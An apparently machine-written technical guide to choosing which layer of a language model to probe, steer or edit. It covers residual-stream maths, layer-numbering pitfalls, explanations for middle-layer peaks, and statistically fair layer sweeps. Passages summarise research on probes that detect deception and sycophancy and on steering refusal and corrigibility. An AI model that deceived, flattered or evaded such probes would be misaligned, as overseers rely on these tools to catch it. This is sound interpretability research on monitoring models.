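# How to choose which layer to probe, steer or edit in a language model

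## Layers, probes, steering vectors and weight edits

A large language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 has 80. A final step turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

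Much of the research on the inner workings of language models deals with activations, the numbers passed between layers. A researcher may train a classifier on them to detect deception, add a vector to them to make answers more truthful, or change a layer's weights to replace a stored fact. Each of these methods requires choosing a layer, and a poor choice can make a sound method look useless. Most of the published evidence comes from open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights. These findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

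### The residual stream

A layer, or transformer block, has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running vector, one per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If $e$ is a token's embedding, and $\text{attn}_k$ and $\text{ffn}_k$ are what the two parts of block $k$ add at that token, then the stream just after block $\ell$ is

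$$h^{(\ell)} = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attn}_k + \text{ffn}_k\right).$$

The value of this vector for a particular token at a particular layer is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B it has several thousand coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a block's output stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it, so a property found at layer 20 may have entered at layer 9. Likewise, a vector added after block 10 of Llama-3.1-8B becomes part of the input to all 22 later blocks. Elhage and colleagues developed their analysis on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, but the architecture has the same additive structure at any size.

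Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, by their count, the blocks below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers studying a concept such as truthfulness look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates, rather than a single coordinate.

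### Reading a direction

To find a truthfulness direction, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A true or a false answer followed each question, and they recorded the activation at the last token after one fixed layer. Call the average activation over true answers $\mu_1$ and the average over false answers $\mu_0$. The simplest candidate for the direction is the mean difference,

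$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

This method takes no training and is cleanest on matched pairs of examples, because the subtraction removes whatever the two members share. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) made such pairs for deception by putting the same unfinished factual sentence after a description of the assistant as honest and after a description of it as deceptive.

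A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, leaving the model's own weights fixed. It scores an activation $h$ by $w^\top h$, which measures how far $h$ reaches along the direction $w$. The mean difference can itself serve as $w$, but it ignores how widely activations spread within each class. Logistic regression learns a better $w$ from labelled examples. Sadeghi and Becker instead compute one directly:

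$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $\lambda$ controls how much it counts. The inverse plays down directions along which answers with the same label vary a lot. A very large $\lambda$ brings back the plain mean difference.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, three true and three false answers make nine true-false pairs, and a probe that scores the true answer higher in eight of them has an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy needs a cut-off score, and no single cut-off suits different kinds of probe. No single cut-off suits different layers either, so AUROC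 is also useful for comparing layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the best adjusted directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89.

A high AUROC shows only that a direction separates the labels well in one dataset. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out examples built like its training data, but 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie.

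### Pushing along a direction

In steering, the researcher moves the activation along a direction while the model runs:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + a\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $a$ is the steering strength. A negative $a$ steers in the opposite direction. Every later block computes with the shifted stream. If $v$ is the mean difference and $a = 1$, the average false-answer activation becomes the average true-answer activation, since $\mu_0 + (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \mu_1$. Bajwa and Poesio rescale all their directions so that a strength of 1 has this meaning at every layer, and they test strengths from −2 to 2.

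Strengths at different layers or in different models are not comparable without this kind of rescaling. The average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma. To correct for this, they add $a\|h\|w$, where $w$ has length 1, so $a = 0.1$ means a push one tenth as long as the activation. They still used strengths ten times smaller for Gemma. Because a hard enough push in almost any direction will change something, they also compared directions at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

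The formula also leaves open which tokens to take activations from and which tokens to steer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the standard recipe as averaging activations over all the tokens of an answer, but Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token. When generating text, Bajwa and Poesio steer every token of the prompt and reply, while Sadeghi and Becker start at the prompt's last token. Most methods use the same layer $\ell$ for all inputs, but *Where to Steer* (2026) writes the formula so that the layer can depend on the input.

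### One direction for both jobs

*Representation engineering* combines reading a model's representations with controlling its behaviour. *Representation Engineering* (2023) organised the work under these two headings. Reading locates directions for concepts such as truthfulness and morality, or for processes such as lying and power-seeking. Control uses these findings to change the model's behaviour. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents reading and control as successive steps. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the field more broadly than steering, because control can also work through the model's weights.

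The programme adds the idea that one direction can be used both to measure a concept and to control it. This working assumption is convenient but only partly right. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction with the best AUROC moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The two-step order also invites the assumption that the layer that worked for reading will work for control.

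### Changing a weight

A knowledge edit is a small change to a model's weights meant to replace one fact and leave the rest alone, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The simplest edit changes one matrix in one layer. The feed-forward network of block $\ell$ ends by multiplying its internal activations $k$ by a matrix $W_\ell$ and adding the product to the residual stream. Replacing $W_\ell$ with $W_\ell + \Delta W$ therefore adds $\Delta W k$ to the stream at that layer.

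In this form, an edit looks much like steering, except that a fixed steering vector adds the same $a v$ whatever the text, while $\Delta W k$ depends on the text through $k$. A clean edit makes $\Delta W k$ large when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and close to zero otherwise, whereas a truthfulness vector is meant to act on every question. The editor checks that the model gives the new answer, that it still does so when the question is reworded, and that it still places the Louvre in Paris.

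### What "layer 14" refers to

Models differ in depth, so researchers often report relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Sadeghi and Becker used layer 14 in their two 32-layer models and layer 21 in a 48-layer one, a relative depth of 0.44 in all three. Relative depth makes results easier to compare across models, but layers at the same relative depth may not do the same thing in different models.

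It also carries over any confusion about the layer number, which is common. Some authors count blocks from 1, as *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* does, and others count from 0. Sadeghi and Becker's layer 14 is counted from 0, so on their definitions it is the stream after the fifteenth block, and its depth by a count of completed blocks is 0.47. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) reports that the steering method ODESteer, on the same 32-layer architecture, gives its layer in Llama-3.1-8B as 14, while its code, counting from 0, uses index 13, which is the fourteenth block. Two studies from the same year therefore use "layer 14" of Llama-3.1-8B for neighbouring places in the model.

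Software can also introduce off-by-one errors in layer numbers. The widely used Transformers library returns a list called `hidden_states`, which contains the embedding output followed by one entry per layer, according to the library's documentation (Hugging Face, *Model outputs*). Entry 0 is therefore the embedding output, and entry 14 is the residual stream after the fourteenth block. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) drops the embedding and numbers the remaining entries from 0, so its "layer 14" is the residual stream after the fifteenth block.

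Choosing a layer also involves choosing where in the block to look. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, which documents a library for inspecting activations, lists separate names for the residual stream as it enters a block, after attention, and as it leaves. The page lists one hook name twice, once for the stream after attention and once under the old label for attention's output alone, which is a different vector.

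In a 32-layer model, then, "layer 14" can mean any of these:

| Convention | Where the activation comes from |
|---|---|
| Count from 1, stream entering the block | after 13 blocks |
| Count from 1, stream leaving the block | after 14 blocks |
| Entry 14 of `hidden_states`, embedding included | after 14 blocks |
| Count from 0, stream entering the block | after 14 blocks |
| Count from 0, stream after attention | after 14 blocks and the attention part of the next |
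| Count from 0, stream leaving the block | after 15 blocks |

From here on, "at layer 14" means in the residual stream just after block 14, unless the text specifies another place. Layer numbers are those used in the cited work.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that in the Qwen2 and Llama code, the final entry of `hidden_states` has gone through an extra normalisation step that the earlier entries have not. That step alone may cause a jump at the end of a layer-by-layer plot. Negative layer indexes can also mislead, because functions in the same library may interpret them differently. In the source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), asking for the stream entering layer −1 returns the input to the last block, while passing −1 to the function that collects the stream layer by layer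 includes the last block's output. In a comment, the developers describe keeping track of indexes and dimensions as the "biggest footgun and source of bugs" in the code.

An error of one layer often matters very little for a probe. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, for example, had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The error matters more when someone claims that one peak comes a layer or two before another, or computes a vector at one layer and adds it at the next. In a weight edit, an error of one layer means changing a different matrix.

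### Three meanings of "the right layer"

The right layer depends on whether the goal is to probe, steer or edit. To find where a probe can read a property, researchers can train one at each layer and compare AUROC on held-out examples. AUROC doesn't show where a steering vector will change the output, so for steering they need to add the vector, generate answers, and check both the answers and any damage to the model's other behaviour. To find where a weight edit replaces a fact cleanly, they need to make the edit and check neighbouring facts.

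There is good reason to keep these apart. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a case where a readable layer was no use for control. Its authors chose layer 9 because probes for all their domains did about as well there as anywhere, then steered at that one layer using the probe's weights. The model's behaviour did not change. The shift appeared at the layer they had targeted and faded within a few more. (The caption of the figure that shows this gives the layer as 8, and warns that the numbers in the figure's title are off by one.)

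Bajwa and Poesio searched separately for the best detection and steering layers in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception the results overlapped, with detection best at layer 12 and steering best across layers 11 to 15. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, detection was best at layer 19 and steering at layers 6 to 10, so steering at the best detection layer would have missed the best steering range by nine layers. They tested only one model and three behaviours, and they judged the steering layers by the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript, not by what it wrote.

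Probe results are an even weaker guide to which layer to edit than to which layer to steer. Once a block has written "Paris" into the residual stream, a probe may be able to recover it at many later layers, including ones whose weights did not help supply it. A good AUROC at layer 25 is therefore weak evidence that layer 25 contains the matrix to change.

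## Why effects so often peak at middle layers

Researchers who repeat a probe or a steering test at every layer often get their best result near the middle of the model. Of the three common explanations, one concerns probing and two concern steering, so evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

| Explanation | Concerns | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers hold the most abstract representation, the one least tied to exact words | Reading | Probe scores rise, peak in the middle and fall again |
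| Later layers undo an early push | Steering | The earlier the push, the less of it reaches the output |
| A late push has few layers left to act through and meets a larger residual stream | Steering | Late steering needs more strength, and part of the loss remains at matched strength |

Most of the evidence on why probes work best at middle layers is correlational. Researchers plot some property of the layers beside the probe scores and see both change at the same depth. The explanations for steering are causal, but much of the evidence for them comes from experiments that removed parts of a model instead of adding a vector to it.

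### Middle layers against the final layer

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models as a source of text embeddings, the vectors that search and classification systems use to represent a text. The 32 tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) and covered classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict each token from the text before it; BERT, which uses the text on both sides; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent-style update. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

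This comparison is between the best of many layers and one fixed layer, so chance alone would produce a small gain even if all layers were equally good. A 16% gain over 32 tasks is too large to be due to chance, but it is stronger evidence against the final layer than for the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in predicting the next token.

To explain the result, they measured how widely the activations spread. Put the activations of a prompt's tokens at one layer into a matrix $Z$, one row per token, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy they mainly use is

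$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The entropy is 0 if all the tokens lie along one direction and $\log n$ if they spread evenly over $n$ directions. In Pythia, it drops in the middle layers and then recovers, and the drop is deeper in larger models, at least between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. Skean and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers filter out noise and keep what the tasks need. They also measured curvature, the average angle between one token-to-token step and the next, and how little the embeddings change after small corruptions such as random character swaps.

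All of these measures tracked task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but that is one small model with 24 layers, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate. BERT is a bigger problem for the idea that compression explains the gain, because its entropy stays high throughout and its intermediate layers still beat its last one.

Skean and colleagues attribute the entropy dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. In their comparison of five image models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, the autoregressive one, and rose until the last layer in the other four. But Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* and found that intermediate layers outperformed the final one on some datasets even in DINOv3, which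 is not autoregressive.

### One token causes the entropy dip

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to the first token of the text, usually a marker that carries no content. Early in the stack, its activation grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in several models, which researchers call a massive activation. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the largest share in the entropy formula satisfies

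$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Suppose the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 99 in the same units, so $p_1$ is at least 0.9999. The entropy is close to zero whatever the other 99 tokens contain.

They then removed the cause by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds at the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The dip therefore comes mostly from one nearly meaningless token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still argue that compressed middle layers suit classification, but in the ablation they tracked entropy, attention and activation size. The compression account still needs a test of whether probe scores in the middle layers also fall when the massive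 activation is gone.

The dip also depends on a model's design. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing a model's normalisation can suppress them. Anyone who uses low entropy to find a good layer should first check whether the low entropy reflects anything beyond the first token.

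### Abstraction arrives in the middle and mostly stays

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, avoided the first-token problem by using only the last token of each text. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations near a given point, and estimated it from the ratios of a point's distances to its nearer and farther neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so including twice as many neighbours means going $2^{1/d}$ times as far, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions and 1.07 times in ten.

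One study measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in five 32-layer models of about 7 billion parameters, using short extracts from three corpora. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, although each activation has 4,096 coordinates. In four models it began to climb at about layer 6 or 7, and the high phase was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the high phase lasted from about layer 17 to 23. Shuffled text produced no such peak, so the peak seems to depend on the model processing meaningful language.

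Probe results changed at the same depth. As the dimension rose, a sentence's length and particular words became harder to recover, while accuracy on grammar and meaning, such as detecting a word that did not fit, reached or neared its maximum. The accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers also levelled off in this phase. OPT supports the link, because its dimension peaked about ten layers late and its probe accuracy also levelled off late. The evidence is still correlational, and Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain their dimension.

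After levelling off, accuracy in most of these tests stayed nearly flat to the end of the model. In these models, abstraction explains why early layers do badly, but not why late layers would do worse than middle ones. A sweep across layers with nearly equal accuracy will still have a best layer, which may be in the middle by chance.

Researchers have described middle layers as both "compressed" and "high-dimensional", and have used both compression and expansion to explain why these layers work well. The two descriptions are in some tension but can both be true, because the entropy compares tokens within one prompt while intrinsic dimension compares last tokens across thousands of texts. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes both compression of redundant information and high information capacity among its four hypotheses for why intermediate layers outperform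 the last.

Brain research offers some indirect support. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that intermediate layers tend to match brain responses best. In 22 of the studies, researchers fitted a mapping from a model's activations to brain responses, which is another way of reading activations and gives only correlational evidence.

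### Where the reading peak moves or disappears

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern on the same benchmark that Skean and colleagues used. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Scores for classification, retrieval and text similarity rose at first, stalled or dipped around 40 to 60% of the way through the model, and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few. Reranking scores stayed flat, and clustering generally improved with depth.

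They also tested whether each layer places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. The middle layers failed this test most often, even though a probe for the exact input token did worst there. A layer from which the input tokens are harder to recover therefore does not necessarily represent meaning better.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, by contrast, repeated Skean's 32 tasks on larger models and found the peak at 25 to 75% of depth, where scores were 10 to 20% higher than in early and late layers. The two groups used different models and different mixes of tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A rule such as "use the middle layer" is unreliable across model families, even for ordinary classification.

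The best depth also depends on what the researcher wants to read. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied a linear probe and the logit lens to the same set of school science questions. The probe, trained on the activations, did best at 25 to 75% of depth. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict there. In the larger models, its accuracy stayed flat until about halfway and then rose towards the end.

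Some small models show no middle peak. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* by Raja and Vats (2025), a probe for the type of prompt (sentiment, arithmetic or question answering) improved right up to the last layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. The evidence is weak, though. The prompts were synthetic, and the paper reports nearly 90% for GPT-2 Medium in the final layers in one test but 73% at the final layer in another that appears to be the same. It also describes DistilGPT2 as peaking in the middle, at layers 5 to 6, although these are the last two of the model's six layers.

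### From features to predictions

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose an account of both reading and steering that divides a model's layers into four stages. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next group builds features, such as the sentiment of a passage. From about halfway, the model turns these features into predictions of the next token, and the last layers sharpen the prediction by suppressing alternatives.

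Lad and colleagues examined GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. With the logit lens, they saw little progress towards the final prediction during the feature-building stage. "Prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens, appeared around the midpoint and were most numerous about 85% of the way through the model. In the final layers, they were outnumbered by neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

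If this account is right, a probe for a concept should do well once the second stage has built the relevant features. A steering vector for that concept should work best at about the same point, because the features exist and the model has not yet turned them into words. A vector that promotes one specific word should be an exception, and keep working at much later layers than a vector for a concept such as honesty.

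*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some causal support by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer, then recomputing only that later layer. The later layer's output changed more when the subtracted contribution came from a middle layer than when it came from one nearer the start or end of the model. So later layers depend heavily on what the middle layers write, although removing a contribution is not the same as adding a vector.

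### Do later layers undo an early push?

A language model can partly compensate for damage, an ability researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is disabled, another layer compensates, and that late feed-forward networks lower the score of the model's top token. If earlier damage has already lowered that score, these networks reduce it less, so the output changes less than one would expect.

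Rushing and Nanda disabled individual attention heads in several models and found self-repair in many later layers (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024). The repair was incomplete and noisy, and the amount varied from head to head. Some of it comes from a small set of "erasure" neurons and some from normalisation. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, and dividing by a smaller length scales up whatever is left.

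Layers that erase earlier outputs may also erase an added steering vector. Suppose each later block removed 10% of the vector. In a 32-layer model, 5% of a vector added at layer 4 would remain at the end ($0.9^{28}$), compared with 19% at layer 16 and 66% at layer 28. Self-repair alone therefore favours steering at the last layers. It can produce a middle peak only if something else makes late steering worse.

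The number of layers left to repair a change may not matter much, even for early layers. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting a middle one did little harm. If more remaining layers meant more repair, models should cope best with losing the first layer, although it may be a special case because it works almost as part of the embedding. McGrath and colleagues also report that disabling one layer affects only a few of the layers after it.

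The measurement is also in dispute. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that setting an activation to zero changes it by an amount that depends on its usual values, and that this can push the model well outside its normal range. Some apparent repair may be a response to that unusual input.

Steering experiments offer little direct evidence that later layers undo early changes. The shift in *Stories in Space* fades quickly, which fits that explanation, but a shift that fades so fast should also fade when the vector is added at a middle layer. A simpler explanation may be that the concept has not formed yet at early layers, so a vector taken there mostly captures differences in wording. A researcher could test the two explanations by measuring how much of the added vector remains at each later layer. If the vector survives and the behaviour still doesn't change, undoing does not explain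 the failure.

### The residual stream gets longer

Every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream tends to grow. If the additions $u_k$ were perpendicular to each other and to the embedding $e$, their squared lengths would simply add up:

$$\|h^{(\ell)}\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\|u_k\|^2.$$

If each layer added a vector of the same size and the embedding were small, the residual stream would be about 1.4 times as long at layer 32 as at layer 16. In real models, the stream grows faster than this near the end. Lad and colleagues found that, across 11 models, the feed-forward networks' outputs got longer with depth and peaked in the final layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the stream's average length, excluding the first token, starts to rise 40 to 60% of the way through the model.

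The residual stream's length can grow abruptly. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports a length in Gemma-2-2B of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. If the vector added between those layers were perpendicular to the stream at layer 22, its length would be about 172, more than twice the stream's length at that layer.

Each block normalises the residual stream before using it, so the length of a steering vector matters only relative to the length of the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 turns a stream of length 75 by about 15 degrees, but one of length 188 by only about 6. As the stream grows with depth, a vector of fixed length therefore becomes a weaker intervention, even if late layers are just as responsive as middle ones.

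If no later block alters the added vector, its direct contribution to the final residual stream is the same whichever layer received it. A late push has less effect on the remaining blocks because there are fewer of them and the push is smaller relative to the stream they read.

### Refusal features in Gemma 2

Khan and colleagues provide some of the clearest figures on how steering declines with depth. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. At each layer, they picked features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that visibly affected the model's output. They then added each feature's direction at strengths of up to 20 to find the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. They counted a feature as a failure if no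 strength in that range was enough.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 (2.7%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 |

The difference between layers 20 and 36 of the 9B Gemma model is far too large to be noise. But each layer has its own dictionary and features, so the comparison is between different vectors as well as different depths. The features selected at layer 36 may have less to do with refusal. The Llama model shows almost no decline, with the average strength needed rising only from 6.1 to 6.7, but its later layer is not as deep as Gemma's layer 36, which did so badly.

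The scoring adds some doubt because the classifier looked for set phrases such as "I cannot" and caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. If steering at layer 36 produced more indirect refusals, the study would have overstated the failure rate there. Khan and colleagues tested only steering meant to increase refusal.

### How much of the late decline is a matter of strength

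Khan and colleagues used the same steering strengths at every layer and say that future work should calibrate them for each layer. Many of the features that failed at layer 36 did lower refusal rates substantially when pushed strongly in the opposite direction, so larger positive strengths might have made some of them work.

Their account of the stream's length makes the result harder to interpret. Steering at layer 24 of the 2B model made the text incoherent, and they say this happened because the longer stream made the same strengths push about 2.5 times harder. That would follow if their code multiplied each strength by the stream's length. But the equation in the paper adds a multiple of the feature's direction that doesn't depend on the stream's length, so a longer stream would make the push relatively weaker. If the equation is right, some of the 46% at layer 36 may have failed because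 the push was too small for the stream. If the code did scale by length, the study had already corrected for the longer stream, and the decline has some other cause.

Other results suggest scaling doesn't remove the whole decline. With Bajwa and Poesio's rescaled strengths, steering for deception and sycophancy still worked best in the first half of Llama-3.1-8B. But this result comes from only one model, and their rescaling corrects for the gap between classes, not for the residual stream's norm.

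Steering at late layers can sometimes help. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B on maths problems in several languages, at layers 4, 12, 20, 34 and 38. Layer 20 was the best overall, but accuracy improved across a broad range of layers. A late layer that would fail Khan's 10-point test may still work for a task that needs only a modest shift.

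A better experiment would set the strength at each layer as a fraction of the stream's average length over the tokens being steered. That average must exclude the first token. If the stream at the first token is 1,000 times as long as at each of 99 others, including it makes the average about 11 times too large, and the middle layers would get a far stronger push than intended.

Even scaling the push to the stream's length biases the comparison between layers. A 10% push has a length of 7.5 at an early layer where the stream's length is 75, and 18.8 at a late layer where it is 188, so the late vector makes a larger direct contribution to the output. Using the same absolute length at every layer instead puts late layers at a disadvantage, because the push that reaches the remaining blocks is weaker relative to the stream. To find out whether late layers respond less, researchers need to try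 a range of strengths at each layer and compare the change in behaviour at equal levels of side effects.

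## Running a layer sweep and reporting it fairly

No fixed depth is reliably best, so researchers usually run a layer sweep, repeating the same probe, steering test or edit at every candidate layer. A sweep is simple to run, but the highest of 32 scores is usually inflated a little by chance.

### The procedure

The same six steps serve for probing, steering and editing:

1. Fix the metric.
2. Split the data into three sets: one to fit the probe, steering vector or editing method, one to choose the layer, and one to report the result.
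3. Sweep coarsely across the whole model.
4. Try more layers around the peak.
5. Freeze the choice.
6. Test once, on the third set.

The metric used to choose a layer should match the metric reported. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layer by AUROC because they planned to report AUROC. An earlier study they drew on chose its layer by accuracy but reported AUROC.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives typical sizes for the split. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to build the steering vector, 300 to choose the layer and 300 for the final test. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, the split was only 204, 68 and 68.

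When data are this scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used 444 programming tasks to train and test a probe that predicted whether a 4-billion-parameter model would solve each one. Di Cicco set aside a random fifth of the tasks, chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the rest, tested once on the set-aside fifth, and repeated this 50 times. The average AUROC of 0.881 measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

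Related examples must stay in the same set, or the sweep may pick the wrong layer. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed for the most frequent letter in a word. In an early trial with about 100 words, the same words appeared in training and test data, and the probe scored a perfect 1.000 with its peak at layer 2. It had memorised the words. With 6,000 words and no overlap, accuracy was 0.845. (The two trials also differed in other ways, including which layers they covered.)

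The smoother the curve, the coarser the first sweep can be. In Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model, the truthfulness vector had an effect of 0.309 at layer 8, 0.194 at layer 16 and 0.041 at layer 24. Someone who tried only these three layers would start refining around layer 8 and find a higher value, 0.455, at layer 10. But in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured how concentrated neuron activity was in four Polish models, and how well that measure spotted made-up names jumped up and down from one layer to the next, so a coarse sweep could easily miss the best layer.

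The first sweep should also cover the whole model. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, and the procedure picked layer 29, the lowest available, in 13 of the 50 repeats, so a better layer may lie below it.

### What a sweep costs

Probing takes little compute because one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a text, yields the activations at every layer. An 80-layer model needs one pass per text, just as a 32-layer model does, but each pass takes more compute and there are more probes to train.

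Steering needs a new pass for every layer and strength. Raj reduced the number of passes by scanning all layers at two strengths, +1 and −1, and then trying eight non-zero strengths at only nine layers around the peak. Editing often takes the most compute, since every fact needs a separate edit at every layer, and every edit needs its own checks.

| Task | Unit | 32 layers, full | 32 layers, coarse then fine | 80 layers, full | 80 layers, coarse then fine |
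|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, five-fold cross-validation | Probes trained | 160 | 70 | 400 | 130 |
| Steering, 300 prompts, eight strengths | Forward passes | 77,100 | 35,700 | 192,300 | 64,500 |
| Editing, 100 facts | Edits | 3,200 | 1,400 | 8,000 | 2,600 |

For probes and edits, "coarse then fine" means testing every fourth layer, then the three layers on each side of the best one. For steering, it means Raj's scheme, with one unsteered pass per prompt and no repeated runs. The steering figures assume that one pass is enough to score a prompt, which is true for multiple-choice answers, but written replies need a pass for every token.

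Saved activations can further reduce the computation needed for steering. Steering at layer 20 doesn't change the outputs of the first 20 blocks, so only the later blocks need to run again. Over a full sweep, this saves about half the computation.

### How much luck inflates the winning score

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model are equally good, and that a probe at any of them has a true accuracy of 0.80. On 100 test examples, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

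$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04.$$

Some layers will score above 0.80 by chance and some below. If their errors were independent, the highest of the 32 would lie on average about 2.07 standard errors above the truth, at

$$0.80 + 2.07 \times 0.04 \approx 0.88.$$

A researcher who reports the winning layer's score on the same examples used to select it would claim 0.88 for a probe whose true accuracy is 0.80, an error called selection optimism. Testing the probe on 100 fresh examples would remove this bias, because it would score 0.80 on average.

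Sweeping more layers inflates the highest score only slightly more. With 80 layers, the highest score would be about 2.43 standard errors above the true score, near 0.90. Using four times as many examples halves the inflation.

The independence assumption is too pessimistic. Neighbouring layers differ by the output of one block, and their probes tend to fail on the same examples. An unusually hard test set lowers every layer's score together, which doesn't affect which layer wins. If the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the inflation shrinks to

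$$2.07 \times 0.04 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

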